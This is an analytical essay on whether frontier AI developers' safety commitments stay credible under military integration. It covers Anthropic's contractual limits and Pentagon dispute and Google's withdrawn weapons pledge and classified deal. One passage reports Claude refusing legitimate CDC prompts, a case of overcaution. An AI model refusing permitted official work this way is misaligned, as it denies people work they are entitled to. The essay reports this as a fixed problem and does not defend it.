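# Military and State Integration of AI Developers and the Credibility of Their Safety Commitments

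## What makes a safety commitment credible, and how state integration can change it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI risks that excludes military settings, also bases its definition on what the models can do, without a fixed threshold of size or computing power. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, have made safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will build, test, release, restrict or report on their models. They also serve armed forces and intelligence agencies, depend on governments for money and permits, and work under laws that can force them to act against their wishes. State integration is the extent of this involvement with the state. Credibility is how far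 a given audience has reason to expect a company to keep its promise when doing so would hurt the company.

Anthropic's dealings with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) show how state integration can make a safety commitment hard to verify. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon have always forbidden two uses of its models: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national-security customers, and Anthropic holds a clearance to support classified projects. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the limits as "purely contractual". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the Pentagon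 uses the model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring cannot block anything. The Pentagon may have respected both limits from the first day, but the public has no way to find out, and Anthropic can do little better.

### The integration ladder

State integration comes in degrees. The lowest is ordinary sales, where a government buys roughly what any large organisation could buy. In August 2026, for example, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Researchers outside government can test a similar model, and the company could lose the government as a customer and carry on much as before.

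Classified deployment puts a model on networks that only people with security clearances may use. The model deployed there may differ from the public one. Officials have described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The rules for the model's behavior may also differ. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how Claude should behave, but wrote it for its "mainline, general-access" models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the constitution does not govern military deployments, so citizens can learn little from it about the models the armed forces have.

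At the next level of integration, a developer depends on state money or permits. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Permits can matter more than the money. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its Top Secret facility clearance, and officials can usually withdraw what they grant. They can also impose a supply-chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds.

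Legal compulsion takes the choice away from the company. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without its limits. Anthropic faced the threat of both exclusion and compulsion in a single meeting, so a company need not go through these stages in order.

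The highest level of integration is state direction, where officials decide what the developer builds and for whom. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that AI in national security is more or less bound to end up this way, because governments have taken charge of every dual-use technology (one with civilian and military uses) that altered the balance of state power. Its precedent is cryptography, which the US government classed as a munition while demanding that users deposit their keys. This precedent doesn't fully support the argument because, as the paper concedes, encryption then spread beyond the regulators' reach.

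### Four kinds of commitment

Usage restrictions, like Anthropic's two, forbid a customer from using a model in certain ways. A breach happens on the customer's side, so secrecy there does the most damage to the restrictions' credibility.

Promises to halt or withdraw concern the developer's own conduct. Companies make them in safety frameworks, which are published policies tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and in joint pledges such as the one from the 2024 Seoul summit. Outsiders will notice a public release that breaks such a promise, but they may never hear of a model that goes only to a classified customer.

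Much of what 15 companies promised the White House in 2023 involves disclosure and outside testing, and their eight commitments include information sharing and public reporting on capabilities and safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which attempts to measure compliance, notes that the first seven signatories made these commitments only for models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. Omissions from a published report are much harder to notice than a missing report, and classification gives companies a respectable reason to omit information.

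International safety commitments are made between governments, or between companies and foreign publics. They share arms control's problem of distinguishing civilian from military use of the same technology.

### How a promise comes to bind

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the standard account of how someone can make a promise or threat believable, which is by visibly and irreversibly giving up the freedom to do otherwise. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. His word alone doesn't prove this, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse to pay it.

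Schelling also found a weakness in this device, which is that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A contract binds only as long as the people who could release the promiser stay out of the negotiation. The public is the audience for a promise to restrict military use, but the military is the other party to the contract, so it is in the negotiation from the start and may well want the restriction gone. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations among other things. In the negotiations over a new deployment, the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but held out on two points. The public took no part in those talks and, because it isn't a party to the contract, usually can't sue to enforce it. Schelling described a corporation's "right" to be sued as the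 power to make a promise, because nobody lends to a firm that no court can hold to its promises.

When no court can enforce a commitment, a company can pledge its reputation instead. Schelling argued that such a pledge cannot work if either the original position or the final outcome is kept secret from outsiders. He added that loopholes weaken a commitment, and that when nobody can observe the thing promised, the parties may have to settle for an observable substitute. For example, a company might promise to publish test results before each release, because outsiders can't check a promise to take care in the same way.

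*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) later distinguished two means of commitment, tying hands and sinking costs, by when the cost falls. A leader who ties hands creates a cost, typically anger at home, that falls only if the leader backs down. A leader who sinks costs bears the cost up front, for instance by mobilising troops, whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though doing so carries a greater risk of war. Fearon conceded that not all real cases fit the no-bluffing result. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) pointed out that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, since it costs money and also improves the odds of winning, and showed that bluffing then becomes possible.

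A developer can tie its hands with a prominent public pledge, or incur a sunk cost by walking away from a contract before anyone asks it to. Walking away looks more impressive but may be weaker evidence of sincerity. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that a state secretly planning to exploit such a lead would also have strong reason to pay the up-front cost, because the later prize is so large. They see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that the promiser recovers only by keeping its word, though hardly anyone has tried this. Even a sincere promise can weaken, they add, if the promiser grows so powerful that the old penalties look trivial or if the people in charge change. Both can happen at least as quickly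 in a company as in a state.

### A simple condition

Take a firm that acts on money alone. If it breaks a promise it gains G, and with probability p the breach becomes known and costs it L, so breaking is worth G − p × L. If it keeps the promise it gains nothing and pays S, whatever penalty the state imposes for keeping it. Keeping is therefore worth −S, and the firm keeps its promise if

p × L > G + S.

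The figures below are invented, including the $200 million, which is no estimate of what any real contract is worth to a developer.

| Invented case | p | L | G | S | p × L | G + S | Does the firm keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 0.5 | $1 billion | $200 million | 0 | $500 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Classified product | 0.1 | $1 billion | $200 million | 0 | $100 million | $200 million | No |
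| Public product, state penalty | 0.5 | $1 billion | $200 million | $400 million | $500 million | $600 million | No |

Only secrecy differs between the first two rows. The promise fails once p drops below 0.2, and at p = 0.1 the loss from exposure would have to exceed $2 billion for it to hold. In the last row, the promise fails even though everything is visible, because the state has made it too expensive to keep.

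Nobody can measure p for a real classified deployment, but the public record suggests that it is low. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the four developers became public only through a lawsuit, which produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Even then, readers could not be sure which terms were in force. In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

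S is easier to see because the government announced it. When Anthropic kept its two limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth followed through on designating the company a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August 2026 that this was unlawful retaliation. But in September the company lost its legal fight to remove the label, as Croxton reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

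The condition leaves out the convictions of the people who run companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it asked for. A cynic would call that hand-tying, and Schelling thought that an observer can seldom tell calculation from instinct in such cases. Employees who would resign over a broken promise also raise L, and those who would talk about it raise p, although talking about classified work can be a crime. The condition also covers only the developer's decision to give way. If the customer quietly ignores a restriction that the developer still believes in, the developer's incentives have little effect.

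### Where integration helps

A programme kept secret from the public can still be open to inspectors with security clearances. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that a supervisor read the full record of each important decision while the public reads a summary. Officials could classify what a record contains but not the fact that it exists. An arrangement like this could raise p inside a classified programme without publishing its secrets.

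Law can raise both p and L. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six oversight arrangements. He rated accountability "failing" for the laboratories' voluntary commitments, since companies report on themselves and no outside body can impose consequences. He rated it "strong" for US medical-device regulation, where officials can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, as Rost acknowledges, but the contrast is hard to dispute. He places Britain's AI Security Institute between the two, as it tests models before release only when developers let it. Rost notes that California's SB 53 already requires the laboratories to report incidents, though it gives nobody authority over deployment.

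Closer ties can also improve security. Outsiders cannot inspect how well a developer guards its models against theft, so they have to take its promise on trust. The vetting a government does before granting a clearance is a fairly demanding independent check on that promise.

All this depends on whom the inspector answers to. An official from the department that buys the model can assess its security well but is poorly suited to enforcing limits the department dislikes. Inspection is also technically limited. Rost observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, whereas tests of an AI model can reveal a capability but cannot prove that one is absent.

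### Three audiences

The public wants to know that a developer's limits hold when nobody is checking, while the developer's own government worries that those limits will stop it from using the system when it needs to. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the fear that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service could narrow what a military can do. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

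A commander planning an operation has good reason to take this concern seriously. Part of it can be addressed without changing the restrictions, for example by giving the customer the right to return to an earlier version of a model and to test each update before it goes live. Anthropic also said that it had never tried to limit particular operations ad hoc and that it would help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A conflict remains, however, because a developer's firmness about its restrictions both persuades the public and worries the customer.

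Foreign governments may give a company's promises little weight, whatever the company does. According to research cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers discussing AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, treated a private firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power. On that view, a developer's restriction lasts only until the US government wants it lifted. To be reassured, a rival would need to know what the visible AI systems can and will do, and that no hidden ones exist. Patell and Guest consider both very hard to verify.

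### Four questions for any promise

The condition and its gaps come down to four questions, which have answers, some of them incomplete, for Claude Gov.

1. Who can see a breach? The Pentagon and perhaps its contractors can. Anthropic has no direct view, and the public has none.
2. Who can override the promise? Anthropic can rewrite its own terms, the two sides can renegotiate them, and Hegseth claimed a power to compel.
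3. What does breaking it cost? For Anthropic the price would be reputation and staff, in amounts nobody outside can estimate. For the Pentagon it would be a contract dispute, if anyone found out.
4. What does keeping it cost? By September 2026 it had cost Anthropic the designation, and the Pentagon was preparing to have all its classified AI work off the company's models by October, as Vincent reported.

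## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2018 to 2026

Google's best-known limit on military work was a public pledge that lasted from June 2018 to February 2025. Anthropic wrote its limits into a contract with the Pentagon, but Google's pledge involved no other party, so Google could change it alone. In April 2026, Google agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified military work.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

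Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI, some of it supplied by Google, to identify objects in drone video as part of finding targets. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, to cancel the work. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports about 4,000 signatures and at least 12 resignations, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports dozens of resignations. Google confirmed it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The contract expired in March 2019, and Palantir, a defence software company, took over the work.

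Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. Most of them were aims, such as avoiding unfair bias. The firmer part was a list of four kinds of AI application that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
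- weapons, and any other technology with a "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly facilitating injury
- surveillance technology that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted international law and human rights

In the same document, Google said it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and it never promised to stay out of military work.

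The weapons item also had a gap. Its test of principal purpose is easy to apply to a missile's guidance system, but a general-purpose model has no such purpose, even if a customer later uses it to choose targets. Google had also declared its "willingness to adapt our approach", so readers could tell from the first day that the text might change.

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that the sale agreement ruled out using its technology for "military or intelligence purposes". In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to participate in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis signed that pledge personally, as did Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist. These details come from *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Turner, a former DeepMind research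 scientist. He was well placed to know about these commitments, but he is not a neutral source, since he campaigned against the 2026 contract and left that June.

Google dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, a decision that *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) attributes to the principles. By December 2022, however, Google had won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud-computing contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Cloud computing was not among the applications the principles ruled out.

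### The deletion

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles, announcing the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote. As reasons, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, nearly as common as the mobile phone, and that governments and international bodies now published their own frameworks. It also said that democracies should lead in the "global competition" over AI, with companies helping them protect people and support national security.

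The first two reasons explain why a company might rewrite an old document, but they have little to do with weapons. The third is relevant to weapons, because a company that refuses to arm democracies may leave them weaker against rivals that face no such refusal. That argument is a much poorer reason for dropping the surveillance item, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms.

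The new text has three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Google added that it would stay consistent with international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 that test had applied to one of the four items, but it now applied to everything. Because Google makes the assessment itself, an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the rule. Google also said that it would consider whether a job needed custom research or only general-purpose technology, a distinction that became important a year later.

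The post did not mention that Google had removed its list of excluded applications. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* showed the removal by comparing the new page with a copy archived in February 2024. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", a remark that Turner says is inconsistent with the post.

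### The classified contract

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced Google's July 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Biddle found in the contract papers that it was for prototypes with purposes from logistics to "warfighting". That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that ran on Gemini. In January 2026 it told its AI contractors to accept terms allowing any lawful use.

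On 27 April 2026, Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement. Google confirmed that it had amended its existing contract and would provide API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's model.

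Neither side has published the terms. The fullest account, from the technology news outlet The Information, relied on one unnamed person. A Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post quoted the main clauses but said Reuters could not verify them. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract* and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* later cited their own sources for some of the terms.

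| Term, as The Information reported it | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose" | Financial Times and Axios each had sources for this, with slightly different wording |
| The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control" | Financial Times had sources for "not intended for"; Google states the same position in public without quoting the contract |
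| Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government operational decisions | Financial Times had sources for the lack of a veto |
| Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request | None; Axios credits The Information |

If the reported wording is right, the limits on surveillance and weapons do not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that "should not be used for" marks a use as unwelcome without making it a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" can be satisfied without a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports both comments.

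The word "lawful" adds less protection than it seems to. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say agencies can also legally buy personal data from brokers and run AI over it. Bullock reads the duty to adjust filters as requiring Google to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. He thought OpenAI's published terms were somewhat stronger, but cautioned that OpenAI had released only part of its contract. The filter clause would damage Google's technical safeguards the most, but it is also the least well sourced.

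Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, defended the agreement in a memo to staff the next day. He wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days and had done classified work before, on cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and veterans' healthcare. He argued that staying engaged would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He agreed that the tools were "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and said that Google's approach matched that of other major laboratories. He added that governments can already run open-source AI on their own systems for national security.

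Walker's last point is true, but it would count for more if open models could do everything the Pentagon wanted from Gemini. His appeal to precedent is also weaker than it looks, because his examples resemble work the 2018 principles expressly allowed. The Pentagon has a better argument, that a company should not dictate policy to an elected government in wartime. Google could accept that and still ask for binding terms on a few uses, as Anthropic did.

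### Why staff pressure failed the second time

On the day Google signed, more than 560 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The number of signatories soon passed 600, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it later reached about a thousand. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The employees argued that because classified networks are cut off from the internet, harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", and that no contract wording would fix this.

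In 2018 a protest was enough to make Google leave Maven, partly because the contract was worth only a few million dollars and the government did not punish Google for leaving. By 2026 the sums were far larger and Google had just seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so both G and S in the earlier condition had risen.

L, the loss Google would suffer by defying its staff, had probably fallen. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. She also said that after Maven, Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Google never announced the contract internally, and some staff did not know the letter existed. Turner learned of the signing at 11:45 p.m. from a group on Signal, a messaging app.

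Fortune also stressed that rivals had already accepted similar terms, which made signing easier for Google to defend. But the willingness of other companies cannot explain much of the difference between the two years, because Palantir was likewise ready to take over Maven in 2018.

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that senior researchers' support for Anthropic in court had added to the worry. A military buyer has reason to be wary of a supplier whose engineers can end a programme. A company that wants defence work therefore has a motive to weaken the pressure from employees that made its pledge believable.

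Turner thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit but might care a great deal if Dean did. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, who then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean never threatened to resign. This is plausible, but Turner has no direct evidence for it. Dean left Google in August 2026, and no public evidence links his departure to the contract.

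Protest has continued since the spring. DeepMind's British staff voted in May to unionise (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon work (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October the engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind over its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, and the researcher Andreas Kirsch left over similar concerns. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. Liguori said in her BBC interview that she was not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life (reported in 王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, "I am ashamed of my work"). If others who leave are under similar terms, the public will learn less from their resignations than it otherwise might.

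Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes its AI Principles, and that staff can raise concerns safely. It has announced no change to the agreement. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text by 20 July, and in September Biddle was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified contract. The Pentagon has meanwhile become less dependent on Google. On 31 August it added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

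### The contest Google left

Google did withdraw from one weapons project after deleting the pledge. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build technology for commanders to direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. On 11 February 2026 it told the government that it was pulling out, citing a lack of "resourcing". Records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

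The withdrawal fits Google's 2025 distinction between bespoke work and general-purpose tools. It also fits the 2018 list, which would probably have excluded the drone contest and might well have permitted the Gemini contract, since Gemini is not principally a weapon. So the deletion may have changed less in practice than either side assumes. But the distinction does little to limit harm on a classified network, because the Pentagon can use a general model for many of the same tasks as a specialised one. Turner welcomed the review as having "teeth", then asked how Google could weigh benefits against harms for uses it would never hear about.

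Google gave up a chance at $100 million, which is a sunk cost of the kind Fearon described and might have reassured the public. But Google hid its reason, and outsiders learned it only because a journalist saw the records. An ethics review that outsiders cannot see may restrain a company without giving them grounds to rely on it.

### Deleting a promise and breaking one

While Google's pledge stood, employees could quote it, and the company could not openly take up weapons work without first changing a public page. When Google changed the page in February 2025, anyone could prove it, and people who cared had more than 14 months, until April 2026, to lower their expectations. Deleting the pledge openly was clearly better in this respect than breaching it silently, which would have left people relying on a promise that Google no longer kept.

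A company also suffers less from exposure if it has already withdrawn the promise it would otherwise have broken. Google took criticism for deleting its weapons pledge in February 2025, when no particular weapons contract was at issue, and by April 2026 its critics had no current company principle against weapons to hold it to. Google was only partly open about the deletion, because its announcement did not mention that the pledge was gone.

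Turner treats DeepMind's 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons as still in force. He argues that building the best AI you can for a military that wants autonomous weapons, with no power to restrict how it uses the AI, amounts to supporting those weapons. He considers the defence that failing to prohibit a use differs from supporting it. The word "support" is vague enough to allow either reading, so the signers can stay silent without clearly breaking the pledge. Turner wants them to explain how the contract is consistent with the pledge, say they no longer hold to it, or resign. He would regard an open renunciation as honest, even if he disagreed with it.

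Turner's own remedy was to make quiet deletion harder. In 25 pages of draft terms, he proposed a review body, staffed by the chief scientist, to advise on contracts. Google could overrule it but would have to list each overruling in a yearly report to all AI employees. To dissolve the body, the company would have to give advance notice and disclose any unresolved findings of non-compliance. The cloud division would get two of the seven seats, and no review could delay a contract by more than ten days. Hassabis referred the draft to two senior policy staff, but Turner had not heard their verdict when Google signed.

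## Anthropic's usage restrictions and the Pentagon's response

Unlike Google, Anthropic kept two of its restrictions throughout a contract dispute with the Pentagon, and officials responded with penalties that the company expected to cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Two federal courts then issued opposite rulings on the penalties.

### From first use to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the military used it in connection with various operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon gained access to Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms in March 2025. Cloud-security approvals followed in June, and the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its two-year agreement in July. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District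 of California found no record that the Pentagon had identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026, although the two limits had applied throughout.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued by email about the last two restrictions, on surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and traded drafts of contract language. Amodei objected that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law never addressed, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. The weapons restriction therefore rested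 partly on a judgement about current models, so Anthropic could drop it as models improve without contradicting itself.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In Fearon's terms, this tied the Pentagon's hands, because an exception for Anthropic would now contradict written policy and invite other suppliers to ask for one. Amodei did much the same that month by publishing an essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

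When they met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then threatened to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. The two threats rest on opposite premises, that Claude is too dangerous to keep in military systems and that it is too valuable to lose. They are still compatible as bargaining tactics, because either would make refusal more damaging to Anthropic.

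Compulsion was a greater threat to the credibility of Anthropic's limits than the Pentagon ending its use of Claude, which would not break them. Under compulsion, Claude would have stayed on military networks without the limits, however sincerely Anthropic believed in them. Hegseth never carried out this threat, so neither court had to decide whether the Act allows such compulsion.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Trump gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and forbade anyone who did business with the military from having commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations, dated 3 March, came under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received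 notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Limits that Anthropic could not enforce

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the two limits existed only in the usage policy, which is why the court called them "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a model once it is running on military systems, or shut it down.

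Anthropic supplied these facts in sworn declarations, and the government offered no evidence against them. They helped the company in court because a supplier with no access to its product can hardly sabotage it during an operation. But without access, Anthropic also could not monitor compliance with its terms. It could sue over a breach of contract if it learned of one, but the only practical way to learn of one was to ask the people using the model. When an Anthropic executive did ask about a military operation, the Pentagon cited the question as a reason for the designation.

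### The Pentagon's case

The operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the existing contract clearly permitted this use and that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working.

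A military planner has reason to worry when a supplier questions an operation, but there is little evidence about this exchange. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell whether the executive had doubted Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop Claude's use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. If officials treat such questions as hostile, suppliers will ask fewer of them, and breaches will be even less likely to be discovered.

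Michael had a stronger complaint about how Anthropic proposed to handle exceptions. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, the company's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. Michael described this as an "approval role" in operational decisions. An officer under attack cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone, though Anthropic may have meant the arrangement as flexibility. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, considering exceptions on request would involve the company in individual decisions, unlike a flat ban.

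The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nobody suggested malice, but the incident shows that safeguards designed for the public can obstruct legitimate official work.

The Pentagon's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government said this was not its "true concern" and that it feared hidden limits in future versions. Anthropic called this "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification", Law&Crime reported.

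The change makes Michael's original memo look weak, but the later argument is stronger. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said at a hearing in May that AI would be totally different in three months and that the model would still be unpredictable even if nobody could switch it off remotely. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before deployment, using prompts that mimic real tasks, and the government gave Lin no evidence that this testing was inadequate. Tests can still miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but this is true of every developer's models, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

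The government answered that it could not trust Anthropic. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A customer that has just fought over two restrictions may well expect a third, but Anthropic had been giving up restrictions throughout the negotiations.

The military most needs dependable tools in wartime. Hegseth had said that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court was unwilling to spare one company a "relatively contained" financial loss by managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision a "resounding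 victory for military readiness", according to Fox News. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted that courts must be able to review national security claims, but thought Lin had given the military's needs too little weight.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons for ordering civilian agencies to drop Claude or forbidding defence contractors from using it in work unrelated to the military.

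### Two laws and two rulings

According to Lawfare, Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to compromise classified military networks. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to purchasing across the federal government. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, according to the law firm Jones Walker, so Anthropic had to bring two cases over the same dispute.

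| Issue | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Covert acts such as sabotage | Manipulation that denies a product's function, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
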